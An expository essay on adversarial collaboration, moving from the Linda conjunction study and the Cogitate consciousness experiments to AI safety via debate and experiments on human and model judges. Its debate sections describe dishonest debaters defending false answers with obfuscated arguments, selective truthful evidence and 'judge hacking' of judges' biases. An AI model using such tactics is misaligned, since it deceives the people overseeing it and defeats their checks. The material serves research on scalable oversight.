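Sincere opponents can argue for years without settling anything, because each side runs its own experiments and explains away the other's. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and state beforehand which results would count against each side. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented this as a new method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done much the same in 1988, in a dispute about goal-setting.

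The 2001 dispute concerned a fictional woman called Linda, who is outspoken and very bright and cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people judge that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people make this mistake because Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

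People sometimes make the same mistake when asked how many women like Linda are "bank tellers and active feminists". Ralph Hertwig suspected that some of them read "and" as including everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He expected the mistake to disappear if the question instead said "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman accepted this wording as a fair test and predicted the mistake would persist.

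Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data. She and the two opponents designed the experiments together, and after the first, each opponent could propose one more. Different groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to each category. The mistake appears when the average estimate for the combined category is clearly higher than the average for bank tellers.

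| Category | Experiment 1: one unrelated category to judge as well | Experiment 2: no other category | Experiment 3: five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Combined, with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Combined, with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction about "and are" held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's held in the second, which he had proposed. Nobody had foreseen that the result would depend on whether people also judged other categories. Both men had expected the wording "bank tellers who are feminists" to remove the mistake, but it did not in the first experiment.

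Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed afterwards. Kahneman considered Hertwig's explanation conclusively rejected and suggested that people think more analytically about a category they judge alone. Hertwig thought that the ambiguity of "and" explained the second experiment well. But Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one factor, and Kahneman accepted that in some conditions people do not rely on resemblance.

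The three then proposed rules that they thought would have improved their own collaboration. Opponents should identify results that would change their minds, at least somewhat, and the arbiter should record how the opponents would interpret unexpected results. The arbiter should also control the data and be free to publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.

Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, from the replication database FORRT, they found the mistake with Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation. They did not find the mistake with James, the other character in the original study. So even a result that both opponents accept may depend on details of the test.

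### Two theories of consciousness

A 2022 review listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain, according to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*. Supporters of these theories had mostly tested them separately, and whether the results supported a theory often depended on the methods they chose.

Global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in this network. The broadcast begins with a sudden surge of activity called ignition.

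Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) starts from features of experience, such as its unity. It identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence its own states as a whole, beyond what its separate parts can do. A quantity called phi measures this power. IIT's proponents think the network with the most phi probably lies towards the back of the brain, where nerve cells form dense, grid-like connections.

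The Cogitate Consortium brought proponents of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory together with neutral researchers. They preregistered the study, recording the predictions, the pass and fail criteria, and the agreed interpretations before the final analysis. The proponents took no part in collecting or analysing the data. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the results.

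The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and showed its subject from the front, the left or the right. Participants had to spot a few target pictures, and the researchers concentrated on the other pictures to separate seeing from doing the task. They recorded blood flow in 120 people (fMRI), magnetic fields in 102 (MEG), and electrical activity from electrodes inside the brains of 34 epilepsy patients. The theories made these predictions:

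| Question | IIT | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | Most clearly at the back; prefrontal activity adds nothing | In the prefrontal cortex too |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Prefrontal ignition when the picture appears and again when it disappears |
| Which areas synchronise their activity? | Early visual areas and areas specialised for faces or objects, for as long as the picture lasts | The specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly |

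### What the recordings showed

To test the first prediction, the researchers trained a program to identify from brain activity what a participant was seeing. Using electrode data, it told faces from objects more than 95% of the time from activity in the back of the brain and about 70% of the time from activity in the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Adding prefrontal activity to activity from the back did not improve the program's accuracy. IIT allows for that result, and so does workspace theory, because it holds that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information without adding to it.

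The results for the direction a face was pointing were harder to reconcile with workspace theory. The program could identify the direction from activity at the back of the brain with all three methods. It could do so from prefrontal activity only with MEG, with about 35% accuracy against 33% for guessing, and that signal may have leaked from the back of the brain. The researchers also found no prefrontal information about which particular face or object was on the screen. The participants had consciously seen these details, so either the prefrontal cortex does not broadcast everything people are conscious of, or these methods missed some of the information there.

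The second prediction went worse for workspace theory. The theory predicted that prefrontal electrodes would respond both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared. Many responded when it appeared, but none of the 655 showed both responses. The same analysis found both at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect them. A defender might say that participants hardly noticed a picture disappearing, since the task did not require them to. Ferrante and colleagues answer that the change to a blank screen clearly altered what participants experienced, so on this theory the workspace should have registered it.

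IIT passed the test of the second prediction. At 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, activity lasted as long as the picture was shown. But information about the direction of a face faded after about half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds. The criterion was lenient, because success with any one of category, identity or direction was enough. If a false theory had a 20% chance of succeeding with each of the three, independently, it would pass about 49% of the time. A true theory would then be at most about twice as likely to pass as a false one, so passing would be weak evidence for a theory, though failing would count heavily against it.

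The third prediction failed for both theories on the preregistered measure. Synchrony between early visual areas and the specialised areas was brief and occurred at lower frequencies than IIT had predicted. The synchrony with the prefrontal cortex that workspace theory had predicted did not appear. A second measure, which the researchers had not planned to rely on, showed the brief prefrontal connection that workspace theory predicts, but still no lasting connection at the back of the brain. Because they chose this measure after the planned one had failed, its result supports workspace theory less strongly than a preregistered success would have.

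### How the proponents responded

In a supplement to the *Nature* article, IIT's proponents accepted that the study had not confirmed their prediction about synchrony. They blamed sparse coverage, because only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that the researchers had relaxed the planned rule for choosing electrodes. The complaint about coverage is reasonable, but the one about the rule is weaker, since Ferrante and colleagues report getting similar results when they restricted the analysis to active electrodes.

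The proponents then claimed that the results support IIT's view that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. This goes too far, because the participants had working prefrontal cortices, so the study could not show what people would experience without one. Other theories also locate consciousness at the back of the brain, including one that traces it to feedback within visual areas.

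According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, proponents of workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. The consortium declared no winner. In 2023, Christof Koch, one of IIT's leading proponents, publicly conceded a bet he had made with the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998 that researchers would discover how the brain produces consciousness within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* connects the concession with the consortium's results, but Koch was conceding a forecast about the field, and he continued to defend IIT.

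Later in 2023, after the consortium had announced its first results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected to press reports that presented IIT as a leading, well-tested theory, and argued that the experiments had not tested the theory's central claims. They also pointed out that IIT implies that an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious. Tononi accepts this implication because he denies that consciousness depends on what a system computes.

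"Pseudoscience" is a poor description of a theory whose proponents publicly made a prediction that could fail and admitted that the study had not confirmed it. Proponents of Adler's psychology never made such a prediction. But the signatories had a point about the theory's central claims, because nobody in the study measured phi.

### The core and the added assumptions

The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2025), which led the consortium, announced that the results challenge core assumptions of both theories. Ferrante and colleagues, however, distinguish each theory's mathematical or computational core (integrated information in one, global broadcasting in the other) from the assumptions its proponents have added about which parts of the brain are responsible for consciousness. The study tested only these assumptions, and the researchers acknowledge that theorists could change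 them and keep the core.

A failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory's core more when the two are closely connected. Suppose the core has a probability of 0.4, and the prediction is certain to succeed if the core and the added assumptions are all true but otherwise succeeds 20% of the time. Failure lowers the probability of the core to about 0.06 if the added assumptions had a 0.9 chance of being true given the core, but only to 0.25 if they had a 0.5 chance. After a failure, proponents therefore have a reason to say that the connection was always loose. Preregistration makes that harder, since the opponents agreed beforehand how central each prediction was.

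The consortium judged the results by a standard from Lakatos, who thought scientists may revise the assumptions around a theory's core as long as the revisions lead to new predictions. IIT's proponents suggest that the synchrony may occur at lower frequencies. So far, this revision only fits the theory to synchrony the study had already found, which stopped while the picture was still showing. The revision would improve the theory if they predicted lasting low-frequency synchrony in new recordings and found it.

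*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a further joint test in monkeys and mice. Koch, Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache are among its authors. IIT's proponents hope that denser recordings in monkeys will settle the question about synchrony. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* mentions that the Cogitate team also devised a second experiment on human participants.

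The joint test made it harder to hide a failure, though it did not make anyone abandon a theory. Without the agreement, workspace theorists could have cited the prefrontal responses to new pictures as a success and said nothing about what happens when a picture disappears. IIT's proponents could likewise have cited only the activity that lasted as long as the picture. Each side had committed itself to a severe test, and anyone can now compare its predictions with the results.

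### Could philosophers agree on how to lose?

Opponents in a conceptual dispute could borrow part of this method. Before van Inwagen's critics looked for a counterexample to rule beta, he and they could have agreed that any case with true premises and a false conclusion would refute it. A neutral logician could then have judged whether a proposed case qualified. The agreement would also have fixed the meaning of the operator N, so that nobody could credit a later version of the rule with the survival of the first.

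They could also test factual claims that support one side. Huemer suspects that people reject the Repugnant Conclusion partly because they cannot grasp large numbers. He and an opponent could agree in advance that if he is right, people who have practised reasoning about large numbers should reject the conclusion less often. If practice made no difference, Huemer would lose one of his reasons for distrusting the intuition against the conclusion. But the conclusion might still be true, and his main argument for it would not be affected.

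Losing conditions are much harder to set for the disputed premise itself, that no population like Z is better than A. In an experiment, opponents can describe a possible result in full without knowing whether it will occur. Neither Hertwig nor Kahneman could find out the students' estimates by thinking about them. But in a thought experiment, as soon as a critic has described the case, the defender can consider it and decide whether to accept the consequence. A defender who agrees to treat a certain verdict on that case as decisive therefore usually knows already whether they share it.

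The opponents could instead let a neutral panel judge cases that neither side had seen when they made the agreement. The defender would then take a risk, since nobody could predict every verdict. But the panel's verdicts would also be intuitions. Someone like Huemer, who thinks a widespread bias produces the intuition against Z, would have no reason to accept a panel that might share that bias. Hertwig and Kahneman, by contrast, disagreed about why students gave their estimates but not about what the estimates were.

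## AI debate and the assumption that lies are easier to refute than to defend

Opponents can narrow their dispute as they argue instead of agreeing on a test beforehand. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers until their disagreement comes down to one small point that a less capable judge can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

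### The rules of the game

A debate has five steps:

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

Developers would train a system by having it debate a copy of itself many times and rewarding it for winning. After training, they could skip the debate and use the system's initial answer.

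If someone asks where to go on holiday, for example, Alice might answer Alaska and Bob might answer Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. If the judge had stopped listening after Alice's point, they would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the express service. If Alice had switched her answer to Hawaii, she would have lost, because switching would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

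Unlike a devil's advocate, these debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues hope that honesty will be the winning strategy. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it holds, false answers seldom survive an equally able opponent, so survival has a high likelihood ratio.

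### Why one line of argument can be enough

A beginner at the board game Go cannot tell which opening move is best, but can count the score at the end of a game between two experts. The winner probably played better, even if the beginner understood none of the moves. Irving and colleagues think a judge could assess far more capable debaters in the same way.

Irving and colleagues support their case for debate with a theorem about computation. It concerns a judge limited to polynomial time, which means that the time the judge needs can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*². Working alone, this judge can check proposed solutions to some problems that the judge could not solve, such as a very large sudoku. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a polynomial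 amount of memory, but the time needed may grow exponentially, as 2ⁿ does, and soon become unmanageable. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues do not expect real systems to reach that limit, so they present the theorem as an analogy.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is false and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be false too. Bob picks out a false one, Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they continue. After 40 halvings, only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has checked 40 sums and tested one number instead of a trillion.

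Bob, however, has to know which half is wrong every time. The debate follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments, so Alice's survival is good evidence about the rest of the tree only if Bob could have steered the debate towards a false claim had there been one.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a smaller version, in which a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20. The table adds the other claims such a debater might make.

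| Range | Dishonest claim | True number of primes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 11 to 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 | 1 |

The honest debater challenges the claim about 1 to 10 and then the claim about 6 to 10. The judge now has only five numbers to check, and 7 is the only prime among them. The dishonest debater could have put the extra prime in another range, but the counts have to add up to nine, so at least one would still have been false.

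In the original example, the dishonest debater claims there are two primes "between 5 and 10" without specifying whether 5 is included. If it is, the claim is true, but the total then counts 5 twice. Barnes and colleagues deal with such ambiguity through cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the original statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it cannot pick whichever meaning is more convenient.

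Irving and colleagues also reported one small experiment, which involved no language. The judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest debater and a liar each named a digit and then revealed three pixels. The honest debater won for 88.9% of the images, even though the researchers gave the liar the win if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested only whether a liar could mislead the judge by choosing which true facts to show.

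### Errors that nobody can find

In 2019 Barnes and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried debate with human debaters. They used puzzles from a physics book, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters often dodged questions and drew attention away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers therefore made the debaters focus on one disputed claim at a time, as in the example with primes.

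This did not help when the honest debater could not tell which claim to dispute. In one debate, Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She believed that without friction it would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that the distances would differ. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

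Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020). These are long arguments that both debaters know to contain an error, although neither can locate it. A debater can build one with only elementary logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses a statement A that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "if A is true, so is F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Exactly one of them is therefore false, but nobody can say which. The debater can then defend both assertions in the same way. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, and still only one is false.

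Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, as Barnes did from thinking about perpetual motion, but doesn't know which step is wrong. If the judge will examine only one step, the honest debater has a 1% chance of picking the flawed one, so the dishonest debater wins 99% of the time. The table shows how surviving such random checks would change the probability that an argument is sound, if that probability starts at 0.2 and sound arguments always survive.

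| Steps checked at random | Chance that the flawed argument survives | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a survivor is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 50% | 2 | 0.33 |
| 90 | 10% | 10 | 0.71 |
| 99 | 1% | 100 | 0.96 |

An opponent who knew where the error was would need only one check. The 2018 theorem avoids the problem by assuming unlimited computing power, which would let the honest debater find any error.

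The judge could instead accept the honest debater's claim that there must be an error somewhere, but a liar could say the same about a long argument that is correct. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps should think there is only about a 37% chance that all of them are right, so the objection would often sound reasonable. Barnes and Christiano found no general way for a judge to tell these situations apart. Every step the judge checks in the correct argument is right, but so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. If the judge followed Aristotle's rule that a solution must identify the fault, the obfuscated argument would usually win.

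The honest debater has an easier task in some cases, such as a debate over whether the 617-digit number RSA-2048 is prime. A quick test shows that it is not, but nobody has managed to factor it. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factors below a certain size and none above that size. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why finding factors is so much harder than testing for primes. They found no comparable sign of dishonest arguments in their physics debates.

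Random checks work better on an argument that does not depend on every step. If an argument fails only when at least 20 of its 100 steps are wrong, ten random checks on a failed argument will find an error about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that unless debaters can reliably find flaws, people can trust only arguments that are robust in this way or short enough to search. They think many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither.

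### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids obfuscation by making one debater write out the whole argument. The other debater picks a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the 100-step example, the honest debater would check all 100 steps and find the error.

If the task takes *T* steps, the honest debater's work is proportional to *T* log *T*, only slightly more than doing the task itself. In the simplest version, the judge answers a fixed number of questions however large *T* is. For example, someone checking a contract drafted by an AI system would have to read only a few sentences, even if the contract ran to hundreds of pages. These guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

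They depend on the assumptions that people can, at least in principle, check the complete argument step by step, and that the debaters can write it all out and predict what people would say about each step. This gives up much of what made the original proposal attractive. Written out in full, the argument about primes below 2⁴⁰ would have about a trillion steps.

When people would give different answers to the same question, the theorem also assumes that small errors about their answers have little effect on the final result. If the probability of each answer changes by at most *δ*, the probability of the final result must change by less than *K* × *δ* for some modest number *K*. The average result of a survey meets this condition because one mistaken answer hardly changes it, but a test of whether an odd number of people said yes fails because one mistaken answer reverses the result. The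 number of human judgments needed grows with *K*². The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that rate.

### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, is meant to keep debates short without requiring anyone to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how probable they are, separately and in combination. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and the debate moves on to that claim. In the last round, people judge a claim small enough to check. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns more the further his probability was from their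 verdict. In earlier rounds, she earns rewards by predicting how Bob's estimates for the parts of a claim will conflict with his estimate for the whole.

In the 100-step example, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. His estimates imply that Alice's argument fails. If Alice challenges a step, it will probably be a true one, and Bob's estimate of 99% will be off by only one percentage point. Alice therefore gains very little from the obfuscated argument, even though neither of them can find the flaw.

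The protocol guarantees that an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover knows the answers to all the smaller claims and the argument is stable. It also guarantees that an estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average across questions, even if the argument is obfuscated, without using much more computing power than the prover. The computation needed to estimate rises exponentially with the number of smaller claims in one round, so Alice would have to present the 100 steps a few at a time.

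Stability means that small errors about the parts of an argument cannot add up to a large error about the whole. Suppose each part has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, however those errors are related to each other,

**P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε**

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether most studies of a drug found that it works. If 60 of 90 studies found that it does, the majority disappears only if at least 15 of those 60 are wrong. If a random 15 are wrong, each of the 60 has a 25% chance of being one of them, and the majority is certain to disappear, so *ρ* is 4. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps is certain to fail if one random step is wrong. Each step has a 1% chance of being that one, so *ρ* is 100.

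The guarantee for honest provers requires stability because Bob's tactic works just as well against a correct 100-step argument. He can still claim that one unknown step is false, and he will be only one percentage point off on whichever step Alice picks. An earlier preprint's definition of stability made the main theorem's proof fail. Three of the six authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

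One objection is that this protocol leaves the practical problem largely in place. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell correct long arguments from obfuscated ones, but under this protocol a correct argument also loses unless it is stable. An expert who is right but can only show it through a long chain of delicate steps would still lose the debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some questions cannot be judged correctly with their protocol, even when both debaters know the answer. But they argue that it fails safely, because a dishonest prover cannot expect to win by obfuscation. A prover needs only one stable argument for a claim, and training would reward finding it. They also think people should distrust any argument that depends on many imprecise human judgments all being exactly right. In mathematics, where long chains of reasoning are normal, the debaters could write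 formal proofs for a computer to check.

This is a good reply to someone worried about rewarding false answers, but whether the protocol would be useful depends on how many correct answers have a stable argument, which the theorem does not establish. Deductive arguments in philosophy fail if a single premise is false, but many have only a few premises. One with four premises has a *ρ* of 4, the same as the drug example. The greater difficulty for such arguments is that a debate about a premise may never reach a step the judge can check.

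### True statements and a false winner

A false answer can also win without anyone saying anything false. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is always true when both debaters play as well as possible. In their simple model, the debaters take turns revealing facts about the world. The judge starts with a probability for each possible fact and updates by Bayes' rule, but will hear only a limited number of facts. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

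Suppose eight of ten people voted in favour of a proposal, and Alice and Bob are debating what share did. The judge initially thinks each vote was equally likely to go either way and has time to see only four of them. Alice gives the true answer, 80%, and Bob says 50%. Alice reveals two votes in favour, and Bob reveals the two against. The judge expects three of the six hidden votes to be in favour, so the final estimate is five out of ten and Bob wins. With time to see all ten votes, the judge would have sided with Alice.

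The judge in this model does not account for the debaters choosing which votes to reveal. A more suspicious judge might do better, but it would have to guess what each debater was leaving out.

### Mistaken judges and the number of judgments

Even if the honest debater can find the error, the judge still has to recognise it. Irving and colleagues worried that a debater might open with a falsehood that the judge already believed. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues more generally that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Debaters might also learn to exploit judges' biases, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls judge hacking.

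Suppose that the honest debater always finds the wrong step, but the judge recognises a wrong step only 80% of the time and rejects a correct one 20% of the time. A flawed argument then survives 20% of the time and a sound one 80% of the time, so survival has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of soundness. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges. With three judges whose mistakes are independent, the ratio rises to about 8.6. If all three always make the same mistakes, it stays at 4.

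The theorems mostly do not address this difficulty. Doubly-efficient debate allows human answers to vary at random but leaves open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a protocol whose guarantee holds for each question, whereas that of prover-estimator debate holds only on average. The new protocol still treats human judgment as a black box and takes its answers as given. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), earlier work on how debaters learn assumed that they do not have to learn how the judge decides and that the answer they settle on is correct. The paper studies debaters who know only a range of possible judges and have to learn from feedback.

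*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines a debate's query complexity as the number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. It concludes that even complex tasks may need very few human judgments. Debate would then require little human supervision, but each judgment would matter more. If the outcome depends on a single check and the judge gets 20% of such checks wrong, 20% of debates will end with the wrong winner, however well the honest debater argued.

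## Experiments with AI debaters and their judges

Whether AI debate works in practice depends on how often real judges choose the right answer. Researchers test this with questions whose answers they know but the judges do not. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer, to see whether adding an opponent makes judges more accurate.

Two studies from 2024 differed on how much debate helps judges. Akbir Khan and colleagues used a reading test in which the debaters could see a long text and the judge could not, and found that judges did better after debate than after consultancy. Zachary Kenton and colleagues added problems in mathematics, coding and logic that the judge could read in full, and found smaller gains. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage in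 the reading test weakened when the judge could see the text too. Part of the gain therefore came from debaters showing the judge evidence, not from the judge checking arguments better. Someone assessing a published philosophical argument can already read all of it, so the experiments without a hidden text are the closer comparison.

### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion. For each question, the researchers wrote a true statement and a false one. In one pair, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, a research reactor, produced a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy, and the false one was that it never sustained a fusion reaction. No outside expert checked the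 statements.

Each judge first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has achieved controlled fusion on Earth. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people who answered correctly and incorrectly. The judges then chose between the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and each wrote three contributions of up to 100 words. In the consultancy version, the researchers assigned one copy a true or false statement to argue for, and the judge could question the copy.

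| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people | 58, then 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people | 57, then 73 |

Consultancy changed more minds than debate, but in both directions about equally. It also raised confidence more, although it brought no gain in accuracy.

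The rise of 16 points after debate is probably an overestimate, because those 92 people happened to start with low accuracy. Another 232 people read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% before the debate to 59% after reading it, before any discussion. That is a real improvement, but 59% is only 9 points better than guessing.

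Among the same 324 judges, 84% of right first answers survived the debate and 65% of wrong ones did, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. If an answer had a 0.2 probability of being right beforehand, survival would raise that to only about 0.24. After consultancy, 56% of right first answers and 59% of wrong ones survived, so survival was no evidence that an answer was right.

Combining judges' votes helped more. Purely for the analysis, the researchers put people who had read the same debate separately into 72 groups of three and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident judges. These weighted votes were right 45.8% of the time before the debates and 65.3% afterwards. A simple majority vote did nearly as well, rising from 43.1% to 62.5%.

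Real discussion did not improve accuracy in one experiment, in which 127 people read a debate and then talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion had worked much better on the four-card problem, where a member with the right answer could show the others why it was right. In the debate experiment, someone who believed a factual claim, such as that a reactor had set a record, could not prove it in a chat room without looking it up.

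### Model judges and their minorities

The same researchers had AI models weaker than the debaters judge the debates, with mixed results. Most of these models could already answer many of the questions correctly. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Its verdicts depended heavily on the order of the arguments. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when that argument came second.

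To study how mistaken judges respond, the researchers instructed some models to hold a false general belief and others to hold the true one. They then formed panels of three or seven judges that read a debate, answered, discussed the question and answered again. Some panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others combined different models with different assigned backgrounds, such as a religion or a political party.

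In the uniform panels of seven, minority judges with the true belief switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. Panels of three showed the same pattern. Minority judges who were right switched more often even though they had been more confident. If right and wrong minority views were equally common before discussion, a minority view that survived discussion in such a panel would be slightly more likely to be wrong, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.9 for being right.

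The researchers suggest that wrong views may have been more persuasive, which would count against the assumption that lies are easier to refute than to defend. Alternatively, they suggest, the models may have been more stubborn when instructed to hold a false belief. The difference was not statistically significant in the panels of three, where they tested it directly. Many of the changes of answer were probably due to conformity, since minority judges in those panels changed their answers about three times as often as majority judges. Requiring the panels to agree made their verdicts less accurate. When most of the judges had the true belief, the panel's verdict was right 92.6% of the time before the discussion and 81.9% afterwards.

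In the mixed panels of seven, the pattern reversed. Minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time, and those with the false belief adopted it 27.8% of the time, so the likelihood ratio was about 1.2. This contrast between uniform and mixed panels has much stronger statistical support than the difference within the uniform panels. It is consistent with a shared blind spot, because copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors. But the mixed panels varied both the models and their assigned backgrounds, so the experiment cannot show which helped.

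### A critic the judge can use

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge solutions. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. In debate, a critic then said whether it agreed and why. In consultancy there was no critic, but the first model always defended its own answer rather than an assigned one.

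The judge had to decide whether the solution was correct. Its score, macro-F1, averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how many more points the judge scored with debate than with consultancy.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
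| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The two small differences could easily be due to chance. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions.

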